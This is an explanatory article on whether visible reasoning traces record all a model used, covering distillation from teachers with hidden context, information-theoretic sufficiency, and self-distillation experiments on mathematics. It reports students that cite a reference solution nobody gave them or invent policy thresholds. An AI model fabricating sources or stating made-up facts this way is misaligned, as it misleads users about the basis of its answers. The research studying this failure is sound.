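# Does a visible reasoning trace record everything the model used to produce it?

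## What would it mean for a reasoning trace to be complete?

A reasoning trace is any written record of the steps towards an answer. Language models produce many traces, and developers use them to train other models. The student is the model being trained, and the teacher is the model, person or system whose outputs the student learns to reproduce.

Suppose a teacher model has a company's travel policy in its context. An employee asks whether a taxi from the airport needs approval in advance, and the teacher answers "yes". A developer adds the question and answer to a student model's training set but leaves out the policy. Nothing in the question favours "yes" over "no". The student can memorise this case or learn that questions of this kind tend to get a "yes", but it cannot learn to read the answer from a document, as the teacher did. Whether including the teacher's reasoning would help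 depends on what the reasoning contains and what other information the student can access. Stating that condition exactly requires some knowledge of how these models write.

### How a model writes and how another learns from it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step the network processes everything in its context (instructions, question, attached files, and the output so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats the process. The probability of a long output is therefore the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply this to a model that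 reasons before it answers. They multiply together the probabilities of each step given the question and the steps before it, then multiply the result by the probability of the answer given the question and every step.

Distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. In the simplest version, the student receives the question and the teacher's text up to some point, and training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's next token more probable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as the average of −log p(next token | question, earlier tokens) over the whole output. The student predicts each token from only the question and the earlier tokens, so anything else the teacher used reaches the student only by influencing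 which tokens the teacher wrote. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) lists the main variants: matching the teacher's predictions, training on whole sequences, training on natural-language rationales, and on-policy training, in which the student writes the text itself and a teacher or the environment scores it.

Reasoning traces differ in who or what wrote them and how much they were edited. A raw chain of thought consists of the reasoning tokens exactly as the model generated them before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes GPT-5.5 as using such internal reasoning tokens before it responds. A reasoning summary is a shorter text that the user gets in place of the raw chain. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users see only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning. A decomposition transcript records how a person or program split a question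 into subquestions, what the answers were, and how they were combined. For example, "Which of these two rivers is longer?" might become two look-ups and a comparison, with a separate copy of a model handling each look-up.

### The sense in which a raw chain of thought omits nothing

While a model generates text, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value cache. The cache exists to save time. Without it, as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains, the network would have to reprocess all the preceding text at every step. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states the consequence as a lemma: with fixed weights, the cached values are a deterministic function of the tokens, so they hold no information that the tokens lack.

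Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this by removing the cache from six models of between 135 million and 4 billion parameters and recomputing everything from scratch. Each model produced the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache. They used greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, so chance played no part in the comparison. An exact match requires the arithmetic to run in the same order. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, rebuilding the cached keys also requires each token's position within the window. Neither requirement involves stored content that is missing from the text.

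The weights, the full context and the earlier tokens together fix the probabilities of the next token. The model then draws that token at random from those probabilities, and the trace records the result. Anyone with the same network, context and raw chain could therefore stop the model at any point and resume with exactly the same distribution. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written tokens are the only route by which a result from a late layer can reach an early layer at a later step, so a sufficiently long serial calculation has to pass through the text.

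Even an answer with no reasoning is complete in this sense, since the weights and context fix its probabilities too. A complete trace also need not be intelligible. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats the tokens as links that carry information from one pass through the network to the next, and notes that none of its theorems requires the chain to be faithful or readable. Experiments would have to determine how much the network computes without writing it down.

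The guarantee requires the same network, context and text, and a student may lack any of them. The travel policy is an example of missing context, which here means what the network received when it answered. In a conversation over several turns with models such as o3, OpenAI discards the reasoning tokens after each turn, so the context for a later answer does not include everything the model wrote. The teacher may also use an unstated fact stored in its weights, which researchers call latent knowledge, and a student with different weights may never have learned it. Finally, someone may have cut or rewritten the trace before it reached the student, as a provider does when it publishes only a summary.

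### Two definitions of sufficiency

To say how much a missing piece of context matters, let X be the question, C the trace, Y the answer and R the hidden input, that is, information the teacher had in its context and the student does not get. Papers usually call R privileged information. The measure is conditional mutual information. I(Y;R|X,C) is the average amount by which learning R reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X and C:

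I(Y;R|X,C) = H(Y|X,C) − H(Y|X,C,R)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when knowing R does not further help predict Y.

A trace is **answer-sufficient** if I(Y;R|X,C) = 0. Given the question and the trace, nothing else in the teacher's context affects the answer.

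A trace is **step-sufficient** if every output token, in both the trace and the answer, depends only on the question and the tokens before it. Formally, I(Y_t;R|X, earlier tokens) = 0 at every position t, where Y_t is the output token at that position.

Step-sufficiency is the stricter demand, and it matches how training works, because the student has to predict the tokens of the trace as well as the answer. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, study a set-up in which one model, with a reference solution in its context, scores text that the same model wrote without it. They derive a training loss that splits into a part that training can reduce and the per-token quantity I(Y_t;R|X, earlier tokens), which does not depend on the student's weights. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the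 matching result for a single position, where the lowest loss a student of any size can reach equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden input.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use these words differently. They call a chain of thought complete if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the chain is known. This is close to answer-sufficiency, but their definition covers the entire prompt, whereas a student in distillation still has the question and lacks only R. They call a chain sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. They also define a causal property, necessity, which holds if changing the chain would change the answer. They note that completeness can hold trivially when the outputs are uninformative. A teacher that answers "yes" to everything satisfies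 I(Y;R|X,C) = 0 with any trace, or none.

Yu and colleagues define sufficiency by intervention, as the probability that inserting the chain would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Unlike the two definitions above, theirs depends on whether the answer is correct. If a teacher misreads the travel policy, writes down its misreading and answers accordingly, the trace may be answer-sufficient, yet inserting it produces a wrong answer. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) uses conditional mutual information within a single trace to find the point after which the remaining text adds no information about the answer. In that paper, R is the rest of the trace, not a hidden input.

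### A file with one bit in it

The smallest possible version of the travel policy file holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher is asked for the bit and always reports it correctly.

If the teacher gives only the answer, a student without the file has one bit of uncertainty about Y. The file would remove all of it, so I(Y;R|X) = 1. The student can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each value, which gives a loss of one bit per example however long it trains.

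Suppose the teacher first writes "the file says 1" and then answers "1". Given the trace, the student predicts the answer perfectly, so the answer term falls from 1 bit to 0 and the trace is answer-sufficient. But the student also has to learn to write the trace. The words "the file says" are the same whatever the file holds, so they add no loss. The next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it adds one bit of loss.

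The chain rule for mutual information shows that this had to happen:

I(C,Y;R|X) = I(C;R|X) + I(Y;R|X,C)

The left-hand side measures how much the trace and answer together reveal about the hidden input. On the right, the first term is the trace's contribution and the second is the answer's. Splitting the trace into tokens turns the right-hand side into a sum of the per-token terms from the definition of step-sufficiency. In this example, the answer alone reveals the whole bit, so the left-hand side is 1 whatever the teacher writes beforehand. If the teacher states the hidden fact in the trace, the gap moves to an earlier token.

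| What is in the training text | Trace term (bits) | Answer term (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I will check the file", then the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A first guess that matches the file nine times in ten, then the correct answer | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| "The file says 1", then the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same text, for a student that has the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

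In the last row, R is part of the information available to the student, so nothing remains hidden. The student doesn't need the file from the start. It can learn to issue the command that opens the file, since the command is the same whatever the file contains. The contents then arrive as input, and the developer leaves them out of the loss because the student did not generate them. The correct answer now follows from text in the student's context. The student can get the bit only by looking it up, because no reasoning from the question could yield it.

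A student without the file is right half the time, whether or not it was trained on the trace. A developer who measured only the loss on the answer might miss this and conclude that the trace had repaired the training data, because that loss drops to zero once the trace is added. Training on the trace also teaches the student to write "the file says", pick a value at random, and answer accordingly, an error known as self-delusion. This happens in practice. Yang and colleagues reproduce an output in which a student cites what "the reference solution says", although it had no reference solution in its context.

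A teacher that always succeeds at a task can still fail to improve its student. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, construct a task in which the hidden input is the rest of the student's own response, which the teacher can see when it scores an early token but the student has not yet written. The teacher succeeds every time, but its recommendations at each token, averaged over what the student cannot see, exactly equal the student's existing probabilities, so distillation changes nothing. For a response of T tokens, the student's success rate stays at 2 to the power 1 − T, which is one in 512 for ten tokens.

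The bit in the file is a clear case because the question gives no clue to it. Reference solutions to mathematics problems are less clear. The problem determines the correct final answer, and if R is a function of X, then I(Y;R|X) is zero by definition, even if the student has no hope of working the answer out, because mutual information measures uncertainty and not effort. Yang and colleagues respond that a question has many valid lines of reasoning, so the particular solution the teacher saw remains uncertain, and that a student that can neither see nor derive it should treat it as a random quantity. The first point is persuasive for a worked solution, which could have been written in many ways. It is weaker for a bare numerical answer, where the student is better described as lacking computing ability. The definitions fit private files, measurements and records best. They also exclude latent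 knowledge, because the teacher's weights stay the same across all training examples and a constant has no mutual information with anything.

### A record for a reader and a target for a student

"The file says 1" helps explain why the teacher answered as it did. It names the source and the content, and an auditor could check it against the file. But training a student on the same sentence without giving it the file teaches the student to fabricate. The reverse can also happen. Someone who knows the answer to a problem may write a derivation that the teacher never went through, but in which every step follows from the question. The student can learn from this derivation, even though it is a false record of the teacher's reasoning.

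Some recent methods produce traces for training and deliberately don't try to record a model's reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) generates traces in the style of the student's own model family to produce useful training text rather than a verbatim reconstruction of the teacher's hidden reasoning. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) edits the student's own attempts, supplies the verified answer only to repair failed ones, and treats the resulting traces purely as teaching targets.

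A trace can serve one of the two purposes better than the other even when no input is hidden. Ding and colleagues wanted traces that were useful to human readers but hard for competitors to distil. They deleted the self-talk ("Hmm", "Wait") and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. In 124 comparisons from 31 questionnaires, which also covered summaries, most participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.17 after training on the originals. Ding and colleagues explain the reordering by saying that a reader can accept a lemma before its proof, while a model has to produce the lemma before it has written the steps that would let it compute the result. The main results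 test both changes together, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from the order and how much from the missing self-talk.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that Llama and Qwen models were most accurate on question-answering tasks after training on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the traces that people in a user study found hardest to interpret. The correctness of a trained model's trace was only weakly related to the correctness of its final answer.

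## What does a student learn from a teacher that knew more?

A student that never receives the hidden input still learns something from a teacher that had it. In small examples, Bayes' rule gives both the student's exact behaviour and the false prediction that accompanies it.

### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example involving two boxes. One holds a prize worth +1 and the other holds a frog worth −1. Both arrangements are equally likely. The teacher learns where the prize is and opens that box. Each record contains the teacher's choice, A, and the contents of the opened box, O, but not the arrangement, Θ.

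A student that has learned these records perfectly predicts well as long as it only watches. Before the teacher moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the teacher opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The student now predicts the prize with probability 1. It is right, because the teacher's choice reveals where the prize is.

When the student chooses, it does not know the arrangement, so it samples a box from its prediction of what the teacher would do, which amounts to flipping a coin. If it opens box 1, it still assigns the prize probability 1, because in the records a prize always followed the opening of box 1. The correct probability is 1/2, since a coin flip reveals nothing about the prize. This is the simplest form of self-delusion. More records would not help, because every one of them ends with a prize.

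The mistake lies in conditioning on A=1, which treats the choice as if it had come about in the usual way, through knowledge of Θ. The alternative is to treat the choice as an intervention, which causal inference writes as do(A=1). An intervention sets A from outside and cuts the link from Θ to A. In the formula, P(A=1|Θ), which was 1 or 0 depending on the arrangement, gives way to a number that is the same for both arrangements. For a coin flip that number is 1/2:

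P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The number cancels whatever its value, so the student's own choice doesn't change the odds. The predicted probability of the prize is then 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This calculation requires the causal order as well as the probabilities. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had just chosen, the records would look the same, but the student would be right to be certain that the chosen box held the prize. If the student can see Θ, conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same answer, because the choice adds no information beyond Θ.

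### Why the student repeats its mistake

Ortega and colleagues also let the student act twenty times in a row on a five-armed bandit, which is like a set of five slot machines. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The teacher knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. In three runs, students that conditioned on their own pulls settled mostly on arms 3, 1 and 2 respectively, though arm 1 was the best. In three further runs, students that treated their pulls as interventions tried several arms, and all finished on arm 1.

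The conditioning student does not recover because each losing pull raises its odds on the arm that just lost. The teacher is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when it is not (0.6 against 0.1), so each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds on it, relative to any other arm, by six. A pull of arm 3 is a third as likely to pay nothing if that arm is the best (0.25 against 0.75), so a loss divides the odds by three, and a losing pull doubles them overall. Under intervention, the pull itself does not change the odds, so a losing pull cuts them to a third.

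Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated this kind of bandit for 2,000 steps while varying how often the teacher erred and how often the feedback was wrong. Where conditioning failed, the student repeated its first random pull to the end and was right one time in five, no better than chance. A small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. Conditioning worked over a wider range of feedback error rates when the teacher made more mistakes, which fits the arithmetic above, since a careless teacher's pulls are weaker evidence. The student that treated its pulls as interventions matched the teacher wherever the feedback was at all informative. Swamy and colleagues call the repetition "latching" and cite earlier reports of learned driving systems that repeated their last steering or braking action.

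### The same error in text

A language model that continues its own output is in the student's position because it receives the tokens it generated in the same form as tokens someone else wrote. Ortega and colleagues consider a four-word exchange in which a person supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second. Ordinary next-token prediction uses all three words as evidence about what the person knows or intends. The correct calculation uses the model's word only as context for the third word, not as evidence.

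*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers questions about a research paper, doesn't know who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, the model's context says that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements often know things the model doesn't, so the model continues as though the name were established.

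A guessed step in a reasoning trace works the same way. Suppose the teacher had the travel policy and wrote, "The policy requires approval for fares above 40 euros. This fare is 55 euros, so the employee needs approval." A student without the policy learns to state a threshold that it has made up. Every conclusion in the training text agreed with the threshold stated before it, so the student applies the made-up threshold consistently, and someone who checks the logic finds no fault after the first sentence.

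In a step-sufficient trace, no token depends on the teacher's hidden input once the question and earlier tokens are given. By the chain rule, the whole output then carries no information about that input beyond what the question gives, so the student's own tokens cannot become false evidence about it.

### The target that training sets

Fix a question and the text so far. The teacher gives the next token y a probability q_r(y), which depends on the hidden input r. The student gives it a probability p(y), which cannot depend on r. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q_r(y) log[q_r(y)/p(y)], averaged over r. This is the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's tokens using the student's probabilities. Let q̄(y) be the average of q_r(y) over r. The logarithm splits in two:

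log[q_r/p] = log[q_r/q̄] + log[q̄/p]

The last term does not contain r, so averaging over r turns the q_r that multiplies it into q̄. What remains of the first term is, by definition, a conditional mutual information. The result is

average loss = I(Y_t;R|X, earlier tokens) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Yang et al., Hossain et al. and Feng et al. all derive this identity. The KL term is zero only when p equals q̄, so the best possible student reproduces the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the hidden input might have been. The mutual information does not depend on p, so neither a larger student nor longer training reduces it. Hossain et al. also prove that q̄ has at least as much entropy as the teacher has on average, so a student that matches q̄ is no more decisive on average than its teacher.

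If a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the teacher's token always matches it, the teacher's probabilities, averaged over the bit, are 1/2 for each value. The remaining loss is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the token matches the bit 90% of the time, the average for each value is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but the remaining loss is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

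| How often the teacher's token matches the bit | Teacher's own randomness (bits) | Loss from the missing bit (bits) | Best student's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The student behaves the same way in every row. A developer who trains on sampled tokens and cannot see the teacher's probabilities observes only the sum of the two middle columns, which is always 1 bit. That developer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the teacher is well informed or answers at random.

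When the hidden values are not equally likely, the student copies their frequencies. If travel policies call for a "yes" in 80% of cases, the student says "yes" 80% of the time. When it samples its answers, it agrees with the policy in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, compared with 80% if it always said "yes".

The average also depends on who wrote the earlier tokens. In text that the teacher wrote, "the file says 1" appears only when the file holds a 1, so the student learns to follow those words with the answer "1" every time. In on-policy training, the student writes those words itself, and the file holds a 0 half the time. If the teacher scores the next token based on the file, the average target for the answer is 1/2 for each value, and the student learns that its own statement is no evidence of what the file holds. If the teacher bases its scores on the student's text instead, the student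 remains falsely certain.

The identity describes averages over the distribution of questions and hidden inputs. If a finite training set pairs each question with a single hidden input, a student can get below the bound on those questions by memorising the pairs. Yang and colleagues argue that this is how reference solutions leak into a student's weights. Each training example pulls the student towards the particular solution that the teacher saw. These pulls cancel when averaged over solutions, but the optimiser applies them a batch at a time. Once the student is close to the average teacher, they make up most of each update.

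### When the average of good advice is bad advice

In earlier research on imitation in games and robotics, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, 2020) proved that a student trained by imitation converges to the teacher's behaviour averaged over situations the student cannot tell apart. They called the difference between this average and the teacher's actual behaviour the imitation gap.

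The Poisoned Doors example from Weihs and colleagues shows how much a student can lose by imitating a teacher that knows more. There are four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code that the student does not know. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2 each. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates this teacher picks one of the three free doors at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −2/3 on average. It could have earned 1 every time by learning the code, but the teacher never enters it. They point out that reinforcement learning (training on rewards) does worse after such imitation than with no imitation at all, because the student first has to unlearn choosing the free doors and then find the code by chance.

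In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student starts in the middle, able to see only a short distance. Its best plan is to walk in one direction until it sees an end, then turn round if the goal is not there. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half of all episodes and right in the other half. A student that imitates it therefore steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If the ends are ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with nine if it walks in one direction. In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

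In a language task, the equivalent of the code is any action that only an uninformed model needs. A teacher with the travel policy in its context has no reason to search for the policy, ask the employee for a copy or admit that it doesn't know. So its traces contain no examples of these responses, which would serve the student best.

The perfect but useless teacher that Feng and colleagues construct fails for another reason. In their task, a response is a string of bits, and it is correct if all the bits are equal. The student flips a fair coin for each bit. The teacher sees the student's finished response and recommends its last bit at every position. If the student wrote 0110, the teacher recommends 0 four times. A teacher that followed its own recommendations would write 0000, which is correct. But the student does not know its last bit while it is writing the earlier ones, and over many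 responses that bit is 0 half the time, whatever came before it. On average, the teacher therefore recommends 0 and 1 equally often, which matches the student's coin flips. The divergence between teacher and student is one bit at every position, and training cannot reduce it.

The result is the opposite if the student trains on strings the teacher wrote. Half of those are 0000 and half are 1111, so the student learns to pick the first bit at random and repeat it, which always succeeds. In effect, it treats its own first bit as evidence about the teacher's hidden bit, the same error it made with the boxes. The error does no harm here because the bits only have to match each other.

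Feng and colleagues also state when a teacher with hidden information does help. The teacher changes the student's next-token probabilities, and those changes, averaged over the hidden input, must make the student more likely to finish correctly when it continues on its own. A high success rate for the teacher does not guarantee this.

### Does the hidden input stay uncertain?

Even a student that knows the question well can't be sure what a private file contains. For reference solutions, Yang and colleagues rely on the fact that a single problem can have many valid solutions.

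That variety makes the mutual information positive, but the resulting loss may not reflect a failure to solve the problem. Suppose a theorem has two equally good proofs, one by induction and one by contradiction, and the teacher follows whichever is in its context. At the token where the proofs diverge, the student has one bit of loss that it cannot remove. But a student that picks either proof at random and completes it has still proved the theorem.

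Yang and colleagues also argue that a student should treat a solution it cannot derive as random, but this argument undermines their theorem. A better student has less of this kind of uncertainty, so the remaining loss depends on the student's capacity, whereas the theorem requires the loss to be independent of that capacity.

Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that much of the obstacle in mathematics is computational. They cut off failed attempts by Qwen3 models partway and let the same model continue, with or without the reference solution. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. The 4-billion-parameter model did so in 67% with the solution and 50% without it. The advantage of having the solution fell from 40 points to 17, with 13 points of the fall coming from the larger model doing better unaided and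 10 from its doing worse with the solution. Each model also started from its own failures, so the two sets of problems may differ. Even so, the larger model managed alone some of what the smaller one needed the solution to do. In the example of the bit in the file, a larger student would still have no more than a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

### When the gap does little harm

Missing information does no harm if the student can recover it from what it observes. An employee who pastes the relevant paragraph of the travel policy into the question gives the student what the teacher had. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in domains like this, where the observations largely identify the task, because conditioning and intervention then give nearly the same predictions.

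A student can sometimes learn the hidden input later from feedback on its actions. Swamy and colleagues analyse tasks in which a hidden fact stays fixed for a whole episode while the student acts and observes the results. They assume that the history eventually identifies the fact and that the student can recover from its early mistakes. Under these conditions, a student trained on-policy approaches the teacher's average reward per step as the episode grows longer. Its long-run shortfall is at most the imitation error that persists late in the episode, multiplied by the most reward it can lose while recovering from a single mistake. For a student trained only on the teacher's records, the bound adds up the errors from the entire episode, and they prove that the shortfall is about that large on some tasks.

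Swamy and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot with a target speed that only the teacher knew. At each step the student could tell whether it was running too fast or too slow, which is enough to find the target eventually. When trained on the teacher's records, a student given the last five steps of history performed worse on average than a student without the history. There was no such sharp decline with on-policy training, in which the teacher supplied the right action for situations the student had reached itself. Late in an episode, the student with the history predicted the teacher's actions better than the one without it.

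A reasoning trace contains no feedback of this kind unless something outside the model responds to it. No token the student writes about a file depends on the file's contents, but a tool's output or a user's reply does. The same distinction matters when a developer trains a model on its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model this way removes self-delusion in the limit if the environment supplies the results of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's text to its training corpus without such results only confirms its errors.

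In mathematics, a student can detect a wrong guess using only the question. If it guesses a root of an equation, it can substitute the guess and compare the two sides. It will do so only if it has learned to check, and a teacher that already had the root in its context had little reason to demonstrate checking.

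## What happens in experiments when the teacher has seen the solution?

Much of the experimental work on hidden input in language models uses worked solutions to mathematics problems. The usual method is self-distillation, in which the teacher is a model with a reference solution in its context and the student is the same model without it. Both start from the same weights, so the teacher has no latent knowledge that the student lacks, and the experiment isolates the effect of the missing context.

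These experiments come in two versions. In the first, the teacher writes answers with the solution in view, and the student trains on that text without seeing the solution. In the second, on-policy version, the student writes an attempt from the question alone. The teacher, with the solution in context, then assigns probabilities to each next token of that attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this work by Robert and Qader (2026), the appeal is that the student gets a signal at every token, as in ordinary distillation, without the need to run a larger model as teacher.

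### Shorter reasoning with less doubt in it

A solution in the context changes how a model writes as well as how often it is right. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They chose 100 problems that the model solved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts, and gave it each question in four ways: alone, with a full correct solution including the chain of thought, with only the final write-up of that solution (about 640 tokens), or with an answer the model had written earlier while it had the full solution. They also counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

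| What the model had besides the question | Average score | Tokens | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Its own earlier answer, written with the solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with chain of thought | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Given the full solution, the model wrote one-seventh as much reasoning and used about one-twentieth as many words of doubt, so it also hedged less per token. With the write-up alone, it was right far more often than without help, but its reasoning was nearly as long and expressed nearly as much doubt. The reasoning therefore became short only when the context included a detailed path to follow, not just a correct result.

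When the model worked unaided, its uncertainty about the next token (the entropy) was about 3.5 times as high at the words of doubt as on average, so these words were not just a habit of style. With the full solution in context, average entropy fell by 43%.

### Why correct traces did harm

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses it had written unaided, and separately on 800 it had written when given the full solution. The unaided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000. The table gives scores on three mathematics competitions and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

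| Training text | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Correct traces written unaided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Correct traces written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The drop is about ten of the thirty questions on AIME24 and more than 130 problems on MATH500, which is far too large to be chance. Every trace in both training sets ended in the right answer, so a developer who filtered for correct answers would have kept them all.

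One problem asks how many ways eight rooks can be placed on a nine-by-nine board so that none attack each other and all are on squares of the same colour. The model's traces reach 40,320 both with and without the solution in context. Without it, the model suggests that the white squares split into two independent blocks, adds that this "might not hold", and works through the rows and columns to check. With it, the model reaches the same structure without expressing that doubt or doing that check.

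The student needs the detour of checking a step, but a teacher with the solution can skip it because its context already confirms the step. A student that learns to continue at the same point has no such confirmation, so it continues whether the step is right or wrong. The teacher's text states no hidden fact, but it fails the test of step-sufficiency because the probability of "wait" at that position depends on the solution.

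On-policy self-distillation hurt performance similarly. Kim and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a problem and favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 54.7 to 56.0. Self-distillation with the full solution lowered the AIME24 score by about 40% and the AMC23 score by about 15%. The teacher's and student's predictions differed most where the student began to reconsider: at one form of "Hmm", the divergence was 6.8 times the average.

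One AIME problem shows what the model lost through self-distillation. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the top row's digits must sum to 8 and that the two digits in each column must sum to 9. It then counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000, dropping the top-row condition it had just derived. It checked its work against the example in the question, but that example meets both conditions and so could not expose the mistake. The model trained with GRPO kept the condition, tried further examples and correctly answered 45.

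The loss of doubt may not be what lowered the student's scores. The two sets of 800 traces also differed sixfold in length, so the student may have learned to stop too early. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words of doubt, even in correct attempts. Scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that the words matter, but the responses also became shorter. A model penalized for writing "wait" or "check" also loses its usual way of starting a second look, so the experiment doesn't separate expressing doubt from acting on it. Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as it could raised its words of doubt from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but most of the drop in the student's scores remained.

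### A student that cites a solution nobody gave it

Yang and colleagues followed on-policy self-distillation over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student dipped at the start and then stayed near its initial value. With a separate, larger teacher that saw only the question, the divergence fell steadily. The loss decomposition predicts the stall, since training cannot remove the part of the loss due to the hidden input. But the stall is not conclusive evidence for this explanation, because the self-teacher uses the student's current weights. The target therefore moves as the student learns, which could also keep the divergence from falling.

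Over the same 100 steps, the student referred more and more often to a reference solution that it did not have. In the example output, the question is whether a sample mean lies within one dollar of a population mean. The student writes that the reference solution uses nine values, so it assumes the sample has nine prices. Later it finishes a calculation, writes that the reference solution's answer is "No", and starts rechecking its work because the two disagree.

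This is self-delusion. The second half of the output is more worrying because an invented verdict led the student to treat a calculation it had carried out as doubtful. The models that Kim and colleagues trained also wrote as if the solution were in front of them, but their error was to leave out a check they needed rather than to add a source that did not exist.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the leak by giving the student less of the teacher's output, but references to the missing solution became more frequent in every version. They were most frequent when the student trained only on the teacher's most probable token, because the hidden solution then determines the whole target. They were least frequent when training adjusted only the student's most probable token, because the solution then affects only how strongly training pushes a token that the student already preferred.

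Even so, self-distillation raised the model's average score on five benchmarks that combine images and text from 51.49 to 52.49. GRPO raised it to 53.86.

### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

Developers often have good answers without the reasoning behind them. They can show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps in between. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured at three levels how strongly such text depends on the answer.

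The first level, wording, measures how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. It excludes words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

The second, called trajectory anchoring, compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in context. If the uncertainty is 2 bits given only the question and the reasoning so far, and 0.5 bits when the answer is added, that token contributes 1.5 bits. The score is the average over all tokens in the trace. It is close to a direct estimate of the mutual information in the definition of step-sufficiency, with the answer as the hidden input.

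The third level measures how much more predictable the trace makes the answer. If the answer carries 4 bits of surprise per token given the question alone and 1 bit once the trace is known, the trace has removed three-quarters of the surprise and scores 0.75. A valid derivation should make its conclusion predictable, so Peng and colleagues treat only disproportionately high values as a sign that the writer has slipped the answer into the text.

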